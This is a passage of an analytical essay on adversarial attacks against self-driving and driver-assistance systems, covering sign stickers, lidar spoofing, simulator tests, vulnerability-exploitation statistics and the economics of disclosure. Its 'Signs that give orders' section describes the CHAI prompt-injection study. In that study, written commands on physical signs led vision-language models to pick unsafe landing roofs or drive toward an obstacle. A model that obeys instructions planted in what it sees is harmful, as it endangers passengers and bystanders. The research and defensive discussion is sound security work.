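The published success rates were a poor guide even to which attack a carmaker should worry about. FTE had the highest rate but never worked in these tests, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car. One version of RP2, which had the lowest rate, worked in all three runs. The two attacks that succeeded did so against the same car. Neither could hide a speed limit sign from it, and each failed even on the stop sign when Wang and colleagues designed it against the other public detector.

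The 6.67% average helps show how exposed the industry is, but an attacker wouldn't pick stickers at random. Anyone who can rent the right car can try all the designs and keep the one that works. Testing one car took Wang and colleagues a bit over two hours. For owners of the vulnerable model, the three successes out of three matter more than the average.

The experiment covered only hiding attacks, two kinds of sign and sunny afternoons. The researchers judged the cars by what they displayed to a driver, so the results don't apply directly to robotaxis. Stickers that work one time in three would fail all three runs about 30% of the time. The attacks dated from 2018 to 2022, while the cars were 2023 and 2024 models, so the results don't show how well newer attacks would work on the same cars.

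Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems high, because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested only one model from each of four. If the untested brand were Toyota, the largest of the five, excluding it would lower the share to about 19%, and even that would hold only if all of a brand's models read signs in the same way.

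### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the failures are due to spatial memorization, their term for how three of the cars retain signs they have detected. Ordinary object tracking discards a lost object within about three seconds. After detecting a sign for only one second, these cars still had it stored a minute later.

Suppose a car needs to register a sign only once to act on it, has five independent chances to do so, and faces an attack that works 80% of the time at each. A hiding attack would have to work all five times, so it would succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), while an appearing attack would have to work only once and would succeed more than 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.2⁵). A researcher who averaged the results over all frames would report 80% for both.

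Real attacks don't work equally well at every distance, so Wang and colleagues divide the approach to the sign into *n* equal stretches of road and measure the attack's success rate, *fᵢ*, in each. A car that can detect the sign from a distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and takes time *t* to register what it sees has *d*/(*vt*) chances to detect the sign, or *d*/(*nvt*) in each stretch. The estimated success rate of a hiding attack is the product of all the *fᵢ*, each raised to the power *d*/(*nvt*).

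A hiding attack can fail because it works poorly at one range of distances. When its designers knew everything about the model, the RP2 attack hid the stop sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. It succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate against a car that remembers signs it has detected was 6.6%.

The formula also suggests that the rooftop test made the attack unusually difficult. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph because that was the car park's limit. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign at that speed, but less than three seconds at 25 mph. If the car needs one second to register a sign, and the stickers have a 90% chance of working in each second, they would hide the sign throughout the approach about 24% of the time at 5 mph and 75% of the time at 25 mph. Motion blur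 might make the stickers less effective at higher speeds, so the real difference is unknown, but the low success rate on the roof isn't a safe estimate for ordinary streets.

An attack that works better on single frames can work worse against a car with memory. The SIB attack has a hiding version and an appearing version. Against six public models that it wasn't designed on, the hiding version worked in 38.9% of frames, and its estimated success against a car with memory was 12.4%. The appearing version worked in fewer frames, but its estimated success against a car with memory was 64.2%.

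A paper could honestly report a large advance in an attack's frame-by-frame success that a driver would hardly notice. One improvement to appearing attacks places a small pattern inside a larger one, so that the small pattern works from nearby and the large one from further away. When Wang and colleagues added this to RP2, its frame-by-frame success rate rose by 22 percentage points, but its estimated success rate against a car with memory rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

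These estimates come from tests on public models. Wang and colleagues didn't show the four cars any false signs, so the attacks that benefit from memory have the least evidence from real vehicles. Two of the same researchers later helped develop DiffSign, an appearing attack described in Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. DiffSign uses an image generator to produce patterns that a detector identifies as a traffic sign but that look harmless to people. The patterns succeeded in 83.3% of physical trials on average, across different distances, angles and lighting.

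That figure measures a different kind of attack from the 6.67%, so comparing the two can't show that attackers are ahead. But if DiffSign worked anywhere near that often at each moment on a car with memory, the car would almost certainly register the false sign. Repeating the rooftop test with appearing attacks would be the most direct way to check whether it does.

Researchers have also tried to design hiding attacks for the whole system from the start. Wang and colleagues list one from 2023, SysAdv, but left it out of their car test because its inventors hadn't shown that it worked on models other than the one it was designed for.

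### Fooling the model and moving the car

Researchers use closed-loop tests to find out whether fooling a model makes a vehicle do anything dangerous. In these tests, the software drives the vehicle, and each action changes what its sensors pick up next. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three complete driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in a driving simulator. The programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, drive using camera images. The researchers left the programs' code unchanged, designed adversarial stickers with full knowledge of each program's model, and put the stickers in the simulated street.

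Stickers meant to make the car stop worked against all three programs. Changing the car's steering was much harder. On a straight road, stickers made TCP's model plan a path to the left, but the car stayed in its lane. On a right-hand bend, they made NEAT's model plan a gentler turn, but the car still took the bend normally.

The protection came from ordinary parts of the software. TCP and NEAT compare the model's planned path with the next satellite-navigation point on the route, and if the two differ too much, the program steers towards the point. A controller then turns the path into steering commands and can also weaken a sudden change. When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rules, its car left the lane. NEAT's car kept turning correctly without its rules, probably because of its controller. The rules also kept the car in its lane when the researchers replaced the model's output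 with a constant left turn, so even a sticker that controlled the model perfectly would have failed in that test.

The programs' designers wrote these rules to correct navigation mistakes, so the protection against stickers was unintended. A similar rule against false stops is harder to imagine. A route shows where the car should go, but not whether a child has run into the road, so a rule that overrode unexplained braking might also override braking in a real emergency. A needless stop is safer than a swerve into oncoming traffic, but in fast traffic it can still cause a rear-end collision.

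An attacker who could also spoof satellite navigation might defeat the steering rules, but Wong and colleagues assumed that their attacker couldn't. They did make the attack easier by turning off the simulator's lighting effects on the stickers, which kept the colours close to the design. The programs dated from 2021 and 2022, and the tests used two places in one simulated town. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the rest of the software can block an attack than of how often it does so in real vehicles.

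*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* describes attacks on two small vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom, which followed a track at one to two metres a second. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. In one attack, a projector cast false lane lines on the ground, and the vehicles steered far from their normal course. They had a single camera, no sensor fusion and a simple controller that converted the model's output directly into steering, so they had no way to check whether the lines were real.

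In the other four kinds of attack, the attacker was already inside the vehicle's software. Altering the steering command after the model produced it caused large deviations with almost no extra computing. Delaying or dropping camera frames slowed the system but hardly changed the steering. An attack that calculated a new disturbance for each frame in several steps affected both the steering and the computer's speed. A monitor could use these differences to tell attacks apart, but it would have to watch more than the computer, because the projected lines left the processing speed normal.

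### What defences stop, and how attackers adapt

Adversarial training is meant to correct the model itself. During training, an algorithm searches for the change to each image that would most increase the model's error, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. Engineers choose the weights *θ* that minimise the average of max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), where *x* is the image, *y* the correct answer, *L* the size of the error and *δ* any change from a permitted set. The method works best against changes in that set. If the set contains only faint changes to pixels, the model isn't trained on other changes, such as bright stickers, and an attacker can use one of those instead.

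The small vehicles had no adversarial training, so their failures are not evidence of how well it works. The makers of the four cars on the roof may have used it, which could partly explain why so many stickers failed, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

Sensor fusion means an attacker has to contend with more than one kind of sensor. A flat sticker can change what a camera sees without changing the shape that lidar measures. Attackers have responded by designing physical objects that both sensors miss, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a separate category. These objects are harder to make than a printed sticker, so fusion does make attacks more difficult. However, it protects some kinds of information better than others. Lidar can confirm that a lorry is ahead, but it can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

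In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested how well fusion protects a vehicle when an attacker disturbs only the cameras. They used two programs from the CARLA competition, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine cameras with lidar. One simulated attack blurred the images, as sound waves can by shaking a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured stripes, as electromagnetic interference can. A third altered the digital images so that detectors would find objects that weren't there.

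In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%, although lidar and the other sensors worked normally. The score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A car that finished 80% of the route but hit a pedestrian and ran a red light would score 80 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 28. A drop of 99% can therefore mean that the car barely moved, that it committed many offences, or both. Sahu and colleagues also found that disturbing the images only at intervals was enough to cause catastrophic failures.

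These results suggest that adding lidar doesn't make a car safe from camera attacks. The programs had learned to use the sensors together, but neither sensor could necessarily replace the other. However, the route was only 1,130 metres long and the attacks were simulated. The false-object attack would also require an intrusion to alter the images inside the car. A manufacturer could design a car to detect a failing camera and use lidar to stop safely.

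Consistency checks are meant to provide that warning. Sahu and colleagues propose a detector, also called AD², that compares the overlapping views of three cameras and looks for sudden changes between consecutive frames, 0.05 seconds apart. It labels the scene as normal or as one of the three attacks. It doesn't need access to the driving program's internal calculations, so a maker could add it to an existing system. In their tests, it detected attacks better than earlier methods and needed less computing.

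Comparing images across cameras and frames suits interference with the camera, because blur and stripes rarely appear in overlapping views the way a real object would. It is less suited to a sticker on a real sign, which is physically there and so appears in the right place in every camera's view and moves smoothly from frame to frame. Checking the detected sign against a map would be more useful, because a false stop sign would be missing from the map.

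Attackers can also design an attack to pass a known check. Zhang and colleagues describe a projector attack, SLAP, that switches the image on and off in short bursts to get past anomaly detectors. Sahu and colleagues accept that stronger attacks on detectors are possible, but argue that the computing required may make them impractical against a real-time system. That is reasonable for an attack computed while the car approaches, but a printed pattern needs no computing at the roadside because the attacker can spend weeks preparing it.

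How reliable a check needs to be depends on whether the car remembers a sign after detecting it once. Suppose the car does, and a check restores a hidden sign only 30% of the time at each of five independent moments. The car would still register the sign about 83% of the time, since one success is enough. Against a false sign, a check that works 90% of the time at each moment would block all five detections only about 59% of the time. A mediocre defence may therefore be enough against hiding attacks, while appearing attacks require a very good one, or software that can discard a sign when later evidence contradicts it.

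### The contest over lidar

Lidar research gives the clearest record of attackers and defenders responding to each other. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that replaying false laser signals was not enough to make Baidu's Apollo detect an obstacle. Even with improved equipment, the false points covered only eight degrees of the horizontal view. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested patterns of up to 200 false points, copied from partly hidden vehicles. These often fooled three kinds of lidar-only detector, at least when the false vehicle was close in front. A later attack, PLA-LiDAR, could inject thousands of points with a chosen shape and position.

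Faking lidar echoes requires precise timing, which gave manufacturers a weakness to work on. A lidar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return. An echo from an object 30 metres away arrives after about 200 nanoseconds, so an attacker must match the lidar's timing very closely to place a false point there. If the lidar shifts its firing times at random within a range of 20 nanoseconds, the false points scatter over three metres and no longer form the shape of a car. Some lidars also give their pulses a pattern, known as a fingerprint, and reject echoes that lack it.

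*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes a team's tests of nine older and newer lidars. Random pulse timing and pulse fingerprints made it much harder to inject a chosen shape, but the team also found a way to make real objects disappear from newer lidars without synchronising with their pulses. Removing an object is easier than injecting one because the false points can go anywhere as long as the real ones are lost.

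Pulse coding has therefore worked against the attack it was designed for, but it leaves lidars open to others. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes one that uses mirrors to send the lidar's own pulses back by a misleading route. These pulses have the correct timing and fingerprint, so there should be no false pulse to reject. The researchers tested one family of spinning lidars at low speed in dry weather. They suggest checking suspicious objects with a thermal camera, but didn't build this into a complete driving system.

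Many automated vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are, by comparing its scans with a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes what it calls the first practical spoofing attack on this process in self-driving vehicles. A carmaker that protects object detection with extra cameras may still depend on lidar for the car's position.

Lidar defences have made some attacks much less practical, though researchers have found others. Attackers who once hoped to make a convincing fake car appear wherever they liked now have to settle for removing objects from the scan or placing mirrors, at least with newer sensors. But older lidars don't gain the new pulse hardware, so both generations may share the road for years.

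### Signs that give orders

In a CHAI attack, the model correctly reads the hostile text on a sign and then follows it as an instruction. Burbano and colleagues used a language model to generate short commands, placed each one in pictures of a scene, recorded how the target model responded, and used the results to generate better commands. A search program then tried combinations of wording and colour until it found a sign that worked across many pictures.

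The researchers tested two vision-language models: GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights. In one task, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, and in another it had to identify a particular police car. The driving tests used DriveLM and a small robotic vehicle with an obstacle in front of it. The table gives the percentage of images for which the model chose the answer the attacker wanted. None of these images was used in the search for the best sign.

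| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, hostile sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, hostile sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Identifying a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

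The evidence is much stronger for GPT-4o than for InternVL. In the DriveLM test, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign present, and the margin of error for that rate overlaps with the margin for its rate with the sign. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, replacing a model with one that reads better could make this attack easier.

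The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance. In the roof test, a well-chosen command in plain colours fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for a poorly worded command in improved colours. Combining the well-chosen command with improved colours raised the rate to 72.8%. Commands also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so people nearby might not understand the sign.

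In one test, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but its output was still to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe. Better obstacle detection alone would not have helped, because the model had already detected the obstacle and gave more weight to an untrusted instruction.

In their driving tests, Burbano and colleagues measured the model's answers to photographs taken by the small vehicle's camera. They didn't demonstrate a crash or attack a production car. Their closed-loop test used a simulated drone, which always chose the safe roof when there was no sign but flew to the unsafe one in 92% of runs with the sign.

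Burbano and colleagues discuss several defences but don't test them. A filter could look for commands in the image or in the model's answer, and the model could be trained to treat such commands as untrustworthy. Requiring proof of who wrote a sign would work in a home, where the vehicle or robot can recognise its owners, but not at roadworks where an unfamiliar worker holds up a handwritten sign. They conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. For a car, a separate check that prevents it from driving into an occupied crossing, whatever the language model recommends, seems a more dependable place to start.

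CHAI opens a new line of attack on systems that let a vision-language model choose the driving action. It would have no obvious way to attack a simpler system that only recognises stop signs and speed limits, because such a system doesn't act on written sentences. Waymo's vehicles fall somewhere between the two, since they use hints from a vision-language model but check the path separately. A written command would have to change the hint and then the path, and the new path would have to pass the check.

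Whether a command could do this probably depends on the action it specifies. An order to drive through pedestrians should conflict with the evidence from other sensors. An order to stop would be harder to reject, as it was for the programs in the CARLA simulator, because stopping is also the cautious response to uncertainty.

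## Whether good-faith demonstrations predict malicious use

Researchers have made a production car miss a stop sign and started another car through its maker's login server. The conclusion that criminals will do the same rests on four premises: the attack is possible, somebody wants its effect, it takes that person less money or effort than other ways of getting the effect, and it works outside a controlled test. A demonstration proves that the attack is possible. If the test was realistic, it also gives some evidence that the attack works in ordinary conditions. It gives hardly any evidence that somebody wants the effect or would find the attack easier or cheaper than the alternatives.

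The stop-sign stickers seem to be a poor choice for most criminals. Somebody who wants to cause a crash at a junction can take the sign down or put a bag over it, which works on every make of car and on human drivers too. The stickers in the rooftop test worked on only one car out of four. They are the better choice only for an attacker who wants automated cars to fail without people nearby noticing anything, perhaps to discredit a manufacturer or to make a deliberate crash look like a software error. The rooftop test isn't evidence that such attackers exist, though they may.

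The login flaw is more worrying because an intruder who can create a login for any customer could remotely get access to a car, which a thief wants, or find out where it is parked, which a stalker wants. But a clear motive and an easy method don't guarantee that someone will commit the crime. In December 2024, researchers revealed that location data from about 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles had been accessible online, according to New Atlas' *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*. The data could have shown a driver's movements in detail, but New Atlas reports no known malicious use before the gap was closed.

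Demonstrations of stopping a robotaxi are mixed evidence of whether attackers would do the same. Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, argue that the more tasks a vehicle automates, the easier it becomes to disrupt, even if making it commit one particular mistake remains hard. They reviewed other people's attacks rather than running an experiment, but their argument fits the simulator tests in which stickers made all three driving programs stop. However, anyone can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, so the stickers are worth the trouble only to someone who wants to be elsewhere when the car stops, or to stop every car that passes.

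### From the test bench to the street

Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026) describes a search by Télécom SudParis researchers for known flaws in the operating systems that carmakers use. They found 1,203 in one version of Automotive Grade Linux and eight in Eclipse S-CORE, a smaller system. The counts differ partly because Automotive Grade Linux includes far more software and partly because more people have searched it for flaws.

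The team then tried one attack on three platforms, targeting SOME/IP, a protocol that programs in a car use to find each other's services. The attack knocked a service offline on Red Hat's AutoSD and on Tesla's software but failed on Android Automotive, probably because Android changes the port numbers that programs receive messages on. The flaw had the same severity score on all three. The researchers ran the software in containers, isolated copies on an ordinary computer, without the makers' custom kernels and hardware protections. The two successes therefore don't establish that the attack would work on a Tesla on the road.

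Hacking contests can involve complete vehicles. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) collects flaws that contestants exploited and sorts them by type of threat and level of risk. These exploits are better evidence that attacks on cars are possible than a demonstration in a software container. But the contest gave people a reason to attack, and a criminal would need a different one.

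Marchiori and colleagues reviewed 14 published attacks on driving models and found four common requirements. Some attacks need the model's internal parameters. Others need to see the model's output for many trial inputs, or to alter the digital image after the camera has taken it. Attacks with printed patterns don't need to alter the digital image, but the attacker has to know which road the target will use and place the pattern carefully. Marchiori and colleagues consider most of these requirements unrealistic for an outsider attacking a carmaker's secret model.

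The objection about roads is strong if the attacker wants to harm one particular passenger, but weaker if the target is a robotaxi fleet, whose cars may pass the same junction all day. Attackers can also get access to the output more easily on some vehicles than on others. They can rent an ordinary car and see how it responds to stickers, but they can't rent a robotaxi and drive it to an empty car park for testing.

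Marchiori and colleagues conclude that keeping models secret is the best protection until better defences exist, although they acknowledge that this is security by obscurity. But secrets can leak. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes a data leak at Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, that could have let an attacker download information about its models and use it to design adversarial examples. A carmaker that relies on a secret model also depends on the security of the servers that store it. The Australian case, in which administrator credentials were in readable code, is a reason for concern.

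### How criminals evade learned models

Attackers' choices are easier to observe in phishing, where criminals attack machine learning every day. They build web pages that imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords, and security companies train models to detect those pages. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether these criminals work the way researchers do. Many published attacks depend on computing a gradient, which shows what small change to an input would most increase the model's error.

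A security company gave researchers data from a phishing detector in daily use. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to check. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks, such as blurring or cropping an image and misspelling a word. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reports that, among 100 pages that got past the detector, attackers had changed the style of the impersonated company's name in 25 and stretched its logo in 11.

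This is good evidence that simple methods work, and weaker evidence that criminals never use sophisticated ones. Two researchers inferred each trick by looking at the page, and only the criminal could confirm its purpose. The sample also came only from pages the detector was uncertain about. If a criminal had used gradients to make the detector accept a page with high confidence, nobody would have sent that page to an expert. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

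They explain the simple tricks by saying that a real attacker takes the cheapest route to the goal. Researchers usually measure the cost of an attack by the number of queries, or inputs the attacker submits to the model before succeeding. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, and the query count left out the time this took, which is probably the largest expense. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and that covered only purchases. Similarly, the price of the infrared equipment that misled sign-recognition models, less than $50, leaves out the work of designing the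 attack.

An attack can be feasible but too expensive to be worth using, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a thief can sell a stolen car for $30,000. Breaking into the maker's server takes $20,000 worth of skilled work and succeeds half the time, so the thief loses $5,000 on average. An ordinary theft costs $2,000 to prepare and succeeds 40% of the time, for an average gain of $10,000. The thief will choose the ordinary theft, even if the server attack has been demonstrated. But if one intrusion opens many cars, the thief pays for the work only once, and the intrusion becomes the better choice when there are more than four cars to steal. Other demonstrations, such as putting a sticker on a sign, give a thief nothing to sell.

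Phishing is only partly comparable to attacks on cars. A phisher can put up thousands of pages and quickly learn which ones get through. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* finds the same pattern in several attacks on deployed models, which began when the attacker found a way to query the model without limit. A car passing a doctored sign gives the person at the roadside much less information. But someone who wants to cause one crash, unlike a phisher, needs a method to work only once and may accept a great deal of effort.

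Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) names Tesla among companies that had faced adversarial attacks on production systems in the previous three years. This supports the view that such attacks are possible on real products, but it doesn't show that the attacks were malicious, because researchers may have carried them out. Researchers often test Teslas, as when Jing used road markings to make Autopilot detect a false lane.

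### How many published flaws attackers use

Ordinary software flaws have a much longer record. Several organisations track which ones attackers have used, and all find that most published flaws never appear in a known attack. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that about 6% have ever been seen exploited. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives 0.8% for 2025, counting only new flaws with a severity score of 7 or more.

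Srijita Basu and four colleagues in Gothenburg examined 413 flaws in automotive software reported between January 2022 and September 2024, according to Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*. Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik* reports that only 17 automotive flaws from that period appeared in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CHIP's *Nieoczywiste zagrożenia dla samochodów?* (2026) gives the same number.

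| Source | Flaws counted | Share with known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyentia | All published flaws, at any time | About 6% |
| VulnCheck | First seen exploited in early 2026, against flaws published then | 1.4% |
| Rapid7 | New flaws of high severity, 2025 | 0.8% |
| Basu and colleagues | Automotive flaws, 2022–2024 | About 4%, if all 17 are among the 413 |

The figures differ partly because attackers have had years to use the older flaws in Cyentia's count and only months to use those in Rapid7's. Some of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's count were published long before 2026, so its percentage isn't the chance that attackers will use a new flaw. The percentage was 1.9% a year earlier, but the fall doesn't necessarily mean fewer attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts roughly 200 flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024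 and 2025. The number of published flaws grew sharply over the same period, so these quickly exploited flaws became a smaller share of the total.

Rapid7 reports the opposite trend. Its count of exploited new flaws rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, and the median time from publication to an entry in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5. The two companies may both be right, since Rapid7 looks only at severe flaws. Both sell security services. Rapid7's numbers are more relevant to a carmaker deciding how quickly to repair a severe flaw, and a low average across all software would be a poor reason to wait.

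Severity is a poor guide to what attackers choose, because a severity score doesn't reflect whether anyone has a reason to use the flaw. According to New Atlas, about 45% of the 413 automotive flaws were rated high severity and another 16% critical. That makes about 250 serious flaws, compared with the 17 in the catalogue.

Seventeen could still be too high a count of flaws used against cars, because cars share software with other products. A flaw in Android, for example, could enter the catalogue because criminals used it on phones. The count could also be too low, since the catalogue lists only flaws with CVE identifiers. The default password that Shah and Curry found had no identifier, so it wouldn't have appeared even if thieves had used it. Apps, websites and cloud services accounted for 36.2% of the 413 flaws, nearly three times their share in earlier research. Thieves also have the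 most to gain from these services, and a company can fix a mistake on its own server without any public record. The catalogue therefore probably misses some of the attacks that matter most to owners.

None of these percentages applies to adversarial stickers or false laser pulses. The weaknesses these attacks exploit rarely have identifiers, so there is no list of published ones, and no official catalogue of the ones criminals have used, from which to calculate a percentage.

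### What an absence of reports can show

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. That search is now about four years old. Savage reached a similar conclusion about published attacks on vehicles. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the same conclusion rather than reporting a new search.

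The lack of reported attacks is good evidence that attacks are rare only if people would recognise one. If stickers on a stop sign make a car miss it and no traffic is coming, there may be no incident to report. If the car crashes, investigators might record an ordinary perception failure unless they think of stickers before somebody removes them. If an attacker steals a car through an app, the police may see only an ordinary theft.

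Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of being recognised and entering a public database. If there had been 20 attacks, the chance of finding no reports would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 200 attacks, it would be about 1 in 30,000. A lack of reports would therefore be good evidence against many attacks but poor evidence against a few. Nobody knows the real recognition rate, but it is presumably much higher for a fatal robotaxi crash, which attracts investigators, than for a driver-assistance display that fails to show a speed limit.

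The record also covers a period when criminals had few automated vehicles to attack. Many ordinary cars already read signs, but a driver who can see the sign limits the damage. Robotaxis have no driver, and they have only recently become common in some cities. The absence of attacks in 2018 is weak evidence about the risk in a city where hundreds of robotaxis operate every night.

There has been no visible rush of copycat attacks, which weighs against the specific fear that criminals copy each new paper within weeks. Researchers have published many attack designs, some with code, and such a rush would have been hard to miss.

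### When publication leads to fewer successful attacks

Publishing an attack method can increase the number of attempts and still make owners safer, because it can also lead to a repair. Suppose criminals try an attack twice a year and succeed half the time, so owners can expect one successful attack a year. A researcher then publishes the method, and attempts double to four a year. If a repair cuts the success rate to 10%, the expected number of successful attacks falls to 0.4 a year. Without a repair, it rises to two.

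The expected number of successes a year is *ap*, where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *p* is the chance that each succeeds. Publication reduces that number if *p* falls by a larger factor than *a* rises. If attempts double, for example, a success rate of 50% has to fall below 25%.

A repair that reaches only some cars may not be enough. If a share *u* of cars gets the repair and attackers choose cars at random, the expected number of successful attacks is 4 × (0.1*u* + 0.5(1 − *u*)), which is below the original 1.0 only when *u* is more than 62.5%. If attackers can recognise unrepaired cars, they will choose those, and the success rate will stay near 50% until unrepaired cars are hard to find.

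The outcome also depends on when the repair arrives. If the researcher publishes in January and the maker repairs the flaw in July, the expected number of successful attacks is 1.0 in the first half of the year and 0.2 in the second. The year's total of 1.2 is higher than the 1.0 expected if the researcher had kept quiet. Over two years, publication leads to fewer successful attacks than silence (1.6 against 2.0), provided that silence would have meant no repair. Waiting until July to publish would be better still if the maker would have finished the repair by then anyway, which is the usual argument for coordinated disclosure.

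All of these numbers are invented. Nobody has established how often criminals attempt a given attack on vehicles before it is published, how many attempts publication adds, or how often an attempt succeeds on the road. The sum also counts a stolen car and a fatal crash as one success each, so a complete version would need to estimate the harm from each.

Data are also missing on how many attackers would have found the flaw without help, though *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a partial answer for software in general. It examined 884 flaws that attackers were first seen using in 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, up from 23.6% a year earlier. For those roughly 256 flaws, the entry can't have given the first attackers the idea, and withholding it would mainly have kept defenders uninformed. Attacks on the other 628 were first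 seen after the entry appeared, but that doesn't prove the attackers learned from it.

The benefit and the risk of publication are both harder to estimate for the stop-sign stickers. There may be no complete repair, which resembles the case where successes rise to 2.0. But if almost nobody wants to use stickers, attempts may start close to zero and would stay close to zero even if they doubled. The main worry would be that publication gives somebody the idea for the first time, and that effect can't be expressed as a multiple of the old rate.

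### Attackers with AI systems

The thief in the earlier example avoided the server because the intrusion required $20,000 worth of skilled work. If an AI system reduced that cost to $1,000, the intrusion would bring an average gain of $14,000 from a single car, more than the $10,000 from an ordinary theft. Years of low exploitation would then be a poor guide to the following year, because the cost that had deterred attackers would have fallen.

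Such a fall in cost is plausible. *The Reality Check of AI-Turbocharged Vulnerabilities* (Maimon, 2026) reports that Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos Preview as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies early access so that they could find flaws in critical software before others had similar tools. Maimon, who works for the vehicle-security company Upstream, argues that AI is changing the economics of finding flaws. Both companies have products to sell in this area, but it is hard to dispute that finding flaws is getting cheaper.

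So far, attackers don't seem especially drawn to flaws found with AI. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* adds that Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, of which only 126 had led to published CVE entries. More entries may follow as companies check the reports.

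The 1.3% doesn't show whether AI has helped criminals, because VulnCheck classified flaws by how the finder discovered them and not by what tools the attacker used. If a criminal used AI to exploit a flaw that a person found years ago, the flaw would count as ordinary. A criminal who discovered a new flaw with AI would have no reason to publish it or to credit the software. Measuring the effect on attackers would require knowing how they prepared their attacks, which the victims usually can't tell.

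AI could also make many demonstrations easier to copy. The SOME/IP attack worked on two platforms and failed on a third because of a difference in configuration. Adapting an attack to each platform takes skilled people time, so many criminals wouldn't bother. An AI system that can test variations with little human effort would make an attack on one carmaker's software more likely to spread to another's. Defenders can use the same systems to find those variations first, but this helps most when they can also repair quickly. It would have helped the two automakers that fixed their login servers in two hours more than it would have helped GM in 2010.

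AI already helps design signs that deceive cars, as it did in CHAI and DiffSign, but somebody still has to go to the road, put up the sign where the right cars will see it, and risk being noticed. A sign also works only on the cars that pass it, while one stolen login method might work on every customer's car in a country. Past attack rates are therefore likely to remain a better guide for stickers and signs than for software intrusion. A published design that reliably fooled a popular car would weaken that expectation, because anyone with a printer could copy it without understanding how it worked.

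## Who may test vehicles, and what a test must show

The only way to know whether a printed design reliably fools a popular car is to try it on that car. The maker can do this at any time. Outsiders can test an ordinary car, but they nearly always need the operator's permission for a serious test of a robotaxi. In the United States, operators also largely judge the results and decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough. There are no federal performance standards for automated vehicles, as Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes in an account of Amazon's robotaxi company.

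| Tester | Usual access | What earns money | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company red team | Code, models, simulators, vehicles | A salary | The company |
| Hired testers | Whatever the contract provides | Time spent | The client |
| Bounty hunters | Their own car, public apps and websites | Each accepted flaw | Usually the company |
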